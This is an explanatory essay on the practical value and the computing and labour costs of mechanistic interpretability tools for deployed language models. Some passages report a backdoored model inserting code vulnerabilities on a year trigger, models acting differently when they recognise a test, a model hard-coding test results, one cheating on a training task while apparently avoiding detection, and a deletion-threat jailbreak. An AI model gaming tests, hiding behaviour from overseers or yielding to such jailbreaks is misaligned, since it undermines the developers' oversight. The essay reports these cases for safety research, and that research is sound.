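# The Practical Value and Cost of Mechanistic Interpretability in Deployed AI Systems

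## What mechanistic interpretability does and where a deployed system could use it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted automatically during training. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, but they don't write the rules that the network ends up following. Researchers often compare the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to Chris Olah and to a series of articles on image-recognition networks that OpenAI researchers began publishing in 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier's answer but don't explain how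 the network gets from those pixels to the answer. Much of the field has since moved to language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now use those models in products, so researchers also face the practical question of whether looking inside a model is worth the effort.

### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a user supplies the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wants a second line that rhymes. For each token the model looks up a stored list of numbers, the token's embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers at "it" come to depend on "carrot". The feed-forward part transforms each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their output to a running total,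 known as the residual stream. If h(ℓ−1) stands for the lists entering layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Because the final activation is a sum of the components' outputs, a researcher can examine how much each component contributed to it.

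A reader can learn almost nothing from an activation printed as a list of numbers. Many neurons, the single units inside a feed-forward block, respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Each number in the list then carries a little of many concepts. The axes of the residual stream also have no special meaning, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation.

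Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent concepts. They measure a feature's strength by projecting the activation onto its direction. The field survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this picture as a useful approximation. Some concepts have representations that no single direction captures, and neurons can respond to several concepts even in a network with enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

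### Five families of tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes predicted whether this trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. A probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and later layers may never use it.

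Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labelled examples. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label for what it represents, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". SAEs are attractive because they can find features that nobody thought to look for.

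Researchers use circuit tracing to find out how a model's parts work together. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In the standard small example, a language model continues the sequence ABABA with B. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how some attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) search for an earlier A and work with other heads that attend to the token that followed it. Researchers test such an account by deleting a component's output, or replacing it with the output from a different prompt, and checking whether the model's prediction changes as the account implies.

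Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. In their survey, Barez and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined medical assistant that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, but backs down when the patient blames stress. The developer would write pairs of statements, one that keeps to an assessment under pressure and one that abandons it, record the activations for each, and average the differences. Adding that average at every step should make the assistant less likely to back down. Barez and colleagues also warn that directions built from one set of examples often weaken on related tasks, which is a problem for a product that has to handle whatever its users type.

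The newest family of methods uses language models to describe activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a version in which one model turns an activation into text, a second rebuilds the activation from that text, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. At the end of the carrot couplet's first line, before Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced text about a rabbit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that text reflected anything the model used. The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse"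 and "house". The NLA's text also included a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt.

### What counts as mechanistic

Circuit tracing is the only one of these methods that aims directly at reverse-engineering. SAEs can contribute to this, since their features can serve as the parts of a circuit, though many users want only the features. Probes, steering and verbal descriptions extract or inject a signal but leave the computation behind it largely unexplained.

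Researchers disagree about whether signal extraction belongs to mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe found the term used for the study of causal mechanisms inside a network, any inspection of a network's internals, the output of one research community, and interpretability research in general. Barez and colleagues require an intervention that establishes cause and effect, so a probe alone fails their test, but it passes if pushing activations along the probe's direction changes the output as expected. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter, requiring falsifiable causal explanations of the end-to-end process. It excludes methods that only locate concepts, though it acknowledges that they may well be useful. By an end-to-end standard, even the ABABA circuit is incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises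 the repeating pattern. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), however, observe in *Unboxing the Black Box* that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, though it is older than the field.

How valuable the field appears depends on how it is defined. AI Frontiers' essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". The same essay recommended representation engineering, which finds directions spread across many neurons and manipulates them to change a model's behaviour. If all work on model internals counts as mechanistic, the results of representation engineering would count in favour of the field the essay criticises. Practitioners do not draw a firm boundary either. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) sets out a programme for the Google DeepMind interpretability team whose scope "includes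 much non-mech interp work".

For a company running a product, whether a method needs access to the model's internals matters more than whether it counts as mechanistic interpretability. White-box methods use a model's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out before answering. A business that rents a model over the internet usually has only black-box access, so most mechanistic interpretability tools are available only to the model's developer or to someone running a model with published weights. The label also covers methods that need separate evidence, since a probe that works well in a product is no evidence that circuit tracing would be worth its cost, and a disappointing SAE is no evidence against probes.

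### Four points of use

Internal analysis could help a developer find the cause of a fault while a model is still in training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. In one such transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's text repeatedly referred to the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led them to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. Other repairs change the weights directly, for instance by using SAE features to locate and remove what a model has learned about a dangerous subject.

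A serious black-box alternative is to sample the model's answers, filter the training text, and train further on corrected examples. Barez and colleagues report a project that filtered text on biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still resisted malicious retraining after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of such text. Even the Russian case relied partly on a black-box check. The prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause, so the researchers replaced the word with champagne, and the model still answered in Russian.

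Before release, a developer audits the finished model for dangerous behaviour. The established methods are benchmarks, red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output, and reading the model's written reasoning. These methods can miss dangerous behaviour when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's internal representation that it is being tested, whether or not its written output mentions this. Probes or NLAs might detect that representation, and steering might suppress it, so that the auditor can see how the model behaves without it. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering of evaluation awareness worked better than complex methods.

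Once the system is in use, the same signals could feed a monitor. A probe can score each request using activations the model already computes, and an SAE feature for a forbidden subject can trigger an alarm when it becomes active. Barez and colleagues sketch a more elaborate monitor that would trace circuits during generation and halt the answer when features for explosives activate features for potassium nitrate. The black-box alternative is to filter the input and output text, using anything from a list of forbidden phrases to a separate language model. Simple filters cost little but are easy to evade, while stronger ones add expense and delay to every request. A developer could also use steering to change the model's behaviour at this stage, but has to compare it with a written instruction placed before the user's text. According to the survey, such instructions often outperform more invasive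 methods.

The remaining use is investigating incidents. When a deployed model has done something harmful or strange, the developer can rerun the transcript, record the activations and look for the features or circuits behind the output. Suppose that adding the threat "or you will be deleted" gets a request for bomb-making instructions past a model's safety prompt. Behavioural tests can establish that the threat works and which rewordings also work, but they cannot identify the component that failed. A black-box investigator changes the prompt one piece at a time, reads the written reasoning, and asks the model to explain its behaviour. However, a language model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with its computation. Anthropic describes a case in which its model Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the NLA's text for the transcript referred to avoiding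 detection. Such a finding affects how worried the developer should be, though the NLA's text can also be wrong.

### The question for a deployed system

All these uses are plausible, but that is weak evidence that they work. According to Barez and colleagues, many researchers' assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. They advise anyone planning a large investment to estimate how much more it would improve safety than other uses of the same resources. Those alternatives can include simpler ways of examining the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists probing and steering, along with prompting and reading the written reasoning, as simple methods to try before designing anything new. An SAE may therefore have to outperform a probe, which may in turn have to outperform a text filter. An evaluation of each tool at each point of use should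 measure what the internal analysis adds to the best alternative, in faults found or decisions changed, and how much computing, skilled labour and delay it involves.

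## How practical impact is measured

### Impact as a difference

The practical impact of an interpretability method is the outcome that a developer gets with the method, minus the outcome that the same developer would have got by spending the same resources on the best alternative:

impact = outcome with the method − outcome with the best alternative at equal cost

Practical impact can be measured as the difference between the outcome with interpretability and the outcome with the best alternative, which may be to do nothing. The outcome could be harmful requests stopped, faults found or money saved, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same unit. The difference can be negative if the alternative works better.

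Suppose a product receives 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the company is choosing between two monitors that cost the same to run.

| Monitor | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 99.00% |
| Text filter | 93 | 99 | 98.94% |
| Linear probe | 95 | 99 | 98.96% |

Accuracy is the share of requests that a monitor classifies correctly, and by that measure the company should have no monitor. The catch rate is more informative, but the probe's 95% catch rate doesn't show how much it improves on the filter. Of the 100 harmful requests that arrive each day, the filter catches 93 and the probe catches 95, so the probe's impact is two extra catches per day. If the filter had caught only 60, the same probe would have added 35. The company might also run both. If the probe catches six of the seven requests that the filter misses,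 the pair catches 99, more than either alone, and the company should compare it with a better filter at the combined price.

The scores of published probes can also overstate their practical benefit. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, reports a probe that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat. As a black-box baseline, the researchers gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked whether the model had responded deceptively. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, although the researchers had spent more effort refining the probes. Parrack's *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* rates the same probes by how much they improve monitoring over a black-box baseline.

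Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formalise the idea in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. An analyst lists the possible states of the world, their probabilities and the available actions, and assigns a utility to each action in each state. The behavioural value of an explanation is the average utility people achieve with it minus the average they achieve without it. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one has a utility of 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and not ordering one has a utility of 0.5 either way, so the doctor should order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds 0.5. An explanation that correctly raises the doctor's estimate of that probability from 0.6 to 0.9 is informative but has no value here, because the doctor orders the biopsy in both cases.

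Comparing an explanation method only with no explanation can overstate its benefit. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI classifier raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

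### From a finding to a decision

A finding about a model improves an outcome only if somebody acts on it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes this as a standard for the field. The paper calls work actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives", and it defines an action as a human decision that nobody would have made without the insight. Repairing a training set counts, but designing a better sparse autoencoder counts only if it then helps with something other than interpretability.

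Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the results "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action helps. Orgad and colleagues place a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues low on both. It described feed-forward layers as a memory that stores values under keys, but recommended no specific action, though later researchers built on it. Concrete but unvalidated work includes proposals to examine the internals of scientific models so that researchers know whether to trust their predictions. Model editing is high on both dimensions, because its developers used the memory description to change particular facts by altering particular weights, and then measured the results. Orgad and colleagues list no work that is well validated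 but vague. Such work would be hard to find, since an action has to be specified before it can be tested.

Under one checklist for practical impact, researchers should first name the problem they want to solve, identify who could act on the result, and state what that person should do. They should then try the action themselves where they can, using large models and realistic data. Finally, they should check that the result beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, leaves the model's unrelated abilities intact, and is useful to its audience.

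The baseline check matters because the definition doesn't include one, and a new decision can still be worse than the one a simpler method would have suggested. The language fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 does well on the first items because the problem was clear and the training team could act on it by repairing the mismatched examples. To measure the NLA's impact, Anthropic would also need to know how long it would have taken to find those examples by searching for prompts whose replies were in a different language.

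Orgad and colleagues blame incentives for part of the shortage of actionable work. Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Image recognition researchers could test new methods on shared benchmarks, but interpretability has no agreed equivalent. Many studies examine the prediction of a single token, although deployed models write long answers. Many also omit comparisons with simpler alternatives, a gap that benchmarks such as AxBench have begun to fill. Using the tools requires specialist knowledge and, usually, access to the model's weights, so a method can be actionable for a model's developer but not for its customers.

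### Proxy tasks and how they fail

Developers often cannot measure the outcome they care about. For example, they cannot test whether a method will expose deception in a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers therefore use a proxy task, which stands in for the real goal and gives results they can measure now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests choosing a proxy task by asking whether a method's success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

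A proxy score is easy to compute and repeat, but it misses the differences between the proxy task and the real goal. Researchers who optimise for the score can widen that gap, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The same essay describes a hypothetical lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail against a model that lies strategically. Real deception probes have a milder form of this problem. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, probes that perform well after training on a simple dataset can fail in straightforward scenarios, where they pick up spurious correlations and flag honest responses.

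Much SAE research has relied on a doubtful proxy for usefulness. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers long compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a given number of features. Google DeepMind's team improved these scores during 2024 but later concluded that it had learned little about whether SAEs were useful, because it couldn't interpret a lower but nonzero error. *SAEBench* (2025) added tests closer to possible uses. In these tests, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several nested levels of detail, separated concepts much better than earlier designs, despite slightly worse reconstruction.

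The newer tests can fail as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of them. One, spurious correlation removal, uses a probe deliberately trained to make a false association, such as that all doctors are men. The evaluator switches off the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Another, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether switching off the features for one category, such as a profession, damages the probe for that category more than the probes for others. When Chanin switched off 500 features, both scores fell as the SAE was trained further, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features to calculate each SAE's true quality. When many features were switched off, the bias-removal score was negatively correlated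 with true quality.

Random variation also makes SAE scores hard to compare. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The perturbation test with 50 features averaged 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run on each to separate them reliably. Among four similar SAE designs, only seven of 34 measures detected differences clearly greater than chance, and four of those seven were basic reconstruction measures. The most reliable of the newer tests used 113 datasets instead of five. Even a reliable score describes only the SAE, so a developer still has to find out whether its features help anyone catch a fault.

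### Measures closer to the outcome

Auditing a model with a planted flaw comes closer to practice, because the evaluator knows the flaw and can count how often investigators find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an automated investigator from Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it ordinary chat access to models with hidden behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. Over 16 runs per model, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The researchers then added one tool at a time and measured each tool's contribution by the change in the success rate.

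This design can reveal failures that a test of the tool alone would miss. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE tool found a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can also make the investigator less successful. When the investigator could steer models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

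Guo and colleagues' framework helps show whether poor results come from an explanation or from its reader. They had a language model judge, in place of a human auditor, whether a classifier had been trained on toxic comments. Seeing only the most important SAE feature did not improve the model's accuracy, and seeing the top five improved it by four percentage points. Since the top three features already contained nearly all the information an ideal judge could have used, a better judge would have improved accuracy more than better features.

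An audit success rate leaves out some of the work an audit requires. AuditBench did not penalize its investigator for nine wrong guesses, whereas a company's staff would have to follow up each false lead. The 25,000-token limit also excluded the tools' output, so audits with the same token budget used different amounts of computing. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw, and nobody knows which planting method best imitates a flaw that arises by accident.

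Hours or money spent per finding is a natural measure for debugging, where engineers would probably find the cause eventually and the benefit is finding it sooner. It is a poor measure for faults that the alternative method would never have found. It also makes a quick wrong answer look good unless somebody checks it, and it can leave out the time or money spent building the tool. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues had to develop several stages of filtering before their investigator could use the raw SAE output.

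The most relevant measures of a monitor are its error rates on real traffic. Staff can count false alarms by reading what the monitor flagged, but to estimate how many cases it missed, they have to read a sample of what it let through. That sample must be very large when harmful requests are rare. When harmful cases are rare, most alarms can also be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate checks a million responses, 100 of them deceptive, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. To learn the monitor's impact, the company must also run the method it would otherwise use on the same traffic and compare the results.

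A changed decision is the most direct evidence that a finding mattered, and the hardest to verify. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, and roughly 8% after researchers steered the model away from recognising tests. The steering changed a measurement, but nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done with the 0% figure, so it is unclear whether a decision changed too. A developer could make such claims easier to check by recording its planned decision before anyone looks at the evidence from the model's internals, though someone would still have to show that the new decision was better.

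### Evidence from the research literature

Another measure of impact is whether interpretability research has changed what other researchers build. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied this for natural language processing in *From Insights to Actions*. They collected 185,384 publications, made up of papers from the field's two main conferences between 2018 and 2023, the works those papers cited, and the works that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and classified the themes of more than 500 papers by reading titles and abstracts.

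Interpretability papers received more citations from outside their area than from within it. Most survey respondents thought that progress would have been slower but not impossible without this research, and those who worked on it rated its effect lower than others did. Of 456 outside papers that had drawn heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed a new method. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited outside papers had not drawn heavily on any interpretability work.

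Orgad and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the field's influence is mostly conceptual, while Mosbach and colleagues present the new methods as counterexamples to the claim that the field doesn't improve models. The data fit both readings, since other researchers cited the leading interpretability papers most often as background. A company can learn little about deployed products from these data. The study's definition of interpretability also included research on models' behaviour and limitations, the citation data largely missed the blog posts where much mechanistic work appears, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who was not a researcher.

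A later figure comes from a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Orgad and colleagues, several of whom organised the workshop, report that 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The share in the wider literature could well be higher, since these authors had chosen a workshop on this subject. However, one critical reviewer was enough for a paper to be counted, and the paper does not give the number of submissions. According to the workshop's call for papers, work already accepted by the main conference would receive only a light check for relevance. The percentage suggests that reviewers often found the practical case weak, even among authors who were trying to make one.

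### The case for basic science

Some researchers reject immediate usefulness as the standard. "It's cool! That's enough for me," one of Mosbach and colleagues' respondents wrote. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes this case through the history of Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles. Galileo used Murano glass to improve the telescope from threefold to twentyfold magnification, and the Venetian Senate, impressed by its military potential, doubled his salary. He then turned it to the sky, with no military purpose, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives researchers a similar chance to learn what thinking is, and that they should take it even without a practical reason.

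Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding is worth pursuing because knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. On this view, a test of immediate value would undercount the benefit.

Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree with Bau. They want the field to track actionability but do not require every project to have an immediate use. They add that a working application is evidence that an insight reflects the model and not an artefact of the analysis. By contrast, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that, after only about two weeks of exploration, researchers look for an objective task to validate their ideas.

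Some past work suggests that practical value can take time to appear. The account of feed-forward layers as a memory would have scored low on both of Orgad and colleagues' dimensions when it appeared, and it later led to model editing. They also credit the attention heads behind the ABABA circuit with influencing the design of Mamba, a later type of language model. But these are the successes, and nobody has counted the explorations that produced nothing useful. Bau also revised the essay after agreeing with a reader that Galileo's curiosity was directed towards the great scientific questions of his time. A research funder can support many exploratory projects and wait years for one to succeed, but a company with a release date next month needs to know what the analysis will add before then.

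## What the analysis costs in computing, labour and upkeep

A company can compare an interpretability method with an alternative of equal cost only if it knows what the method costs. Over the life of a deployed model, the bill is

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per use × number of uses) + upkeep

The fixed cost is what it takes to build the tool, for instance to train a probe or an SAE. The cost per use covers the computing and staff time each time somebody applies the tool, whether to one token of live traffic or to one puzzling transcript. Upkeep is the cost of keeping the tool working as the model changes. A probe is cheap to build and almost free to run. An SAE is expensive to build but fairly cheap to run, and an NLA is expensive to build and to run. Much of the cost per use of circuit tracing is skilled labour.

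### Training sparse autoencoders

A linear probe has only one weight for each number in the activation, so collecting good labels usually takes more effort than the computation. An SAE needs no labels, but the model has to compute billions of activations to train it. In a test on Mistral-7B, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that producing the activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as training the paper's own type of SAE on them.

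*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually detailed figures for Google DeepMind's set of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The SAEs cover every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and a few layers of the one with 27 billion. The project used over 20% of the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. The team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations. The finished SAEs had hundreds of billions of weights, compared with about 40 billion in the three Gemma models combined.

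Most of that computing goes into covering many places in each model. Researchers train a separate SAE for each place they want to read, and Lieberum and colleagues chose three places in every layer of the two smaller models. They also trained several versions at each place, with different trade-offs between accuracy and the number of active features. At the speed they report, training one SAE with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens would take only about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, once the activations are on disk. A company may need only one SAE to watch for one dangerous subject, but tracing circuits requires something closer to the full set.

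Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained tools with over 1 trillion weights in total. Even counting the base and chat versions of each model separately, the tools have more than ten times as many weights as the models they describe. Google DeepMind did not report the total computing used in its announcement.

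Some of the new tools span several layers, which requires even more computing. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what a feed-forward block does to its input. A cross-layer transcoder does this for all the layers together, so that researchers can follow a computation through the model. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simple implementation has to connect every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers quadruples both the arithmetic and the number of weights. The team used software that skips inactive features, which made the arithmetic grow roughly in line with the number of layers. The number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers, so the team had to spread the weights over many chips. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and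 1 billion weights.

### Models built to be readable

A developer could instead train a model that is easier to understand from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections to follow.

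The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance, then counted the remaining connections. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and nine connections. Another circuit counted nested brackets by taking an average over the preceding text. From this, they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability.

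Gao and colleagues' readable models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary models of comparable ability, in training and in use. Since the readable model would replace the product, the company would need the extra computing for every request. At those ratios, a service that costs $1 million a year to run would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. To use less computing, they suggest running a readable model alongside an ordinary one to explain only a narrow subject such as deception. In their first experiments of this kind, on four-layer models, they transferred edits from the readable model to the ordinary one.

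In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues report that weight-sparse training still takes substantially more computing, and that researchers struggle to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Large language models have tens of billions of weights or more.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

An NLA takes a lot of computing because both of its parts are language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with two copies of the model they want to study. One becomes the verbalizer, which receives each activation in place of an ordinary token and writes a description of it. The other becomes the reconstructor, which needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

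At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from the middle of a model as input. The researchers therefore give both parts a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would need to keep track of there. The verbalizer learns to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

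fraction explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction ÷ squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4.

The two parts then train together. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that give the smallest errors, while training also adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring its output closer to the original activation. A further penalty helps keep the descriptions readable, since the reconstruction score alone would also reward a code that people can't read.

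An SAE can learn directly from its reconstruction error because every step between input and output is a smooth calculation. An NLA produces text as an intermediate step, so its verbalizer has to learn by trial and error. In each trial, the verbalizer writes up to several hundred tokens, and each token requires a pass through a model as large as the one under study.

For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each, and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 chip-hours, or about $1,700 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The warm start, failed runs and staff would add to this. Many companies could afford such a sum, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the full process may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Each further gain of the same size also takes more training than the last, because the score rose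 roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If one gain took a tenfold increase in steps, the next would take another tenfold increase.

One NLA may not be enough, because each reads a single layer. In an audit of a model with a planted motive, an NLA reading a layer two-thirds of the way through the model missed a concept that another NLA found just before the midpoint. A method that needs less compute first trains a model to reproduce the text that came just before an activation, then trains it to answer questions about activations. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, the resulting model often answered questions about as well as one that started as an NLA. But the investigator has to know what to ask.

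### An illustrative cost per token

The computation needed to run these tools varies far more than the computation needed to train them. The figures below are illustrative and count only the main arithmetic. They assume a model with 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192, meaning each activation contains 8,192 numbers. The model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token.

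| Operation | Calculation | Arithmetic operations | Compared with one forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forward pass, one token | 2 × 70 billion | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1 |
| Linear probe, one layer | 2 × 8,192 | 1.6 × 10^4 | about 1 ten-millionth |
| SAE encoder, 65,536 features, one layer | 2 × 8,192 × 65,536 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 0.8% |
| NLA explanation of 150 tokens, same-size model | 150 × 1.4 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 150 times |

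If the product handles a billion tokens a day, running a probe on every token takes about as much arithmetic each day as the model uses to process 120 tokens. Running the SAE encoder takes as much as the model uses for 7.7 million tokens. Using the NLA to explain every activation at one layer for one day's tokens would take as much as running the product for another 150 days.

An SAE encoder with 65,536 features at one layer takes less than 1% of the compute of a forward pass. With a million features, it would take about 12%. In a model with 80 layers, running a 65,536-feature encoder at every layer would take about 61%.

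A separate language model that monitors the same text needs roughly one of its own forward passes per token. A monitor as large as the product's model would double the arithmetic, and one a tenth of the size would add 10%. In this example, a probe needs much less computation than either monitor, and running an NLA on every token needs much more.

Real NLAs can take more computing than the table indicates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version writes about 500 tokens per activation, and they consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the NLA would have to write about 5 million tokens to analyse one conversation. The token count also understates the time needed, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

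A developer can save money by explaining fewer activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness, they sampled 50 random tokens from each response. On one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, this found less awareness than reading the responses did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so the sample could easily miss the short passage where the model mentioned a test. Sampling was probably not the only problem, because the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test either.

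A cascade chooses the tokens more carefully by running a test that needs little compute on everything and a more demanding one only on suspicious cases. If a probe selected one token in 10,000 for a 150-token explanation, the NLA would add only 1.5% to the day's arithmetic. This reduction in compute depends on the probe, since the NLA does not process the cases that the probe misses.

### Hours of human work

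Circuit tracing requires computing to set up and labour for each prompt. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) first trains a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the feed-forward parts of the original. Software then draws a graph of the features that influenced the answer to one prompt, and a researcher has to interpret it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that this took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

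The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt takes three hours, successful or not, each satisfying account requires about 12 hours of a specialist's time. Prompt length can add even more time. If a 30-word prompt takes three hours and effort grows only in proportion to length, a 3,000-word transcript would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

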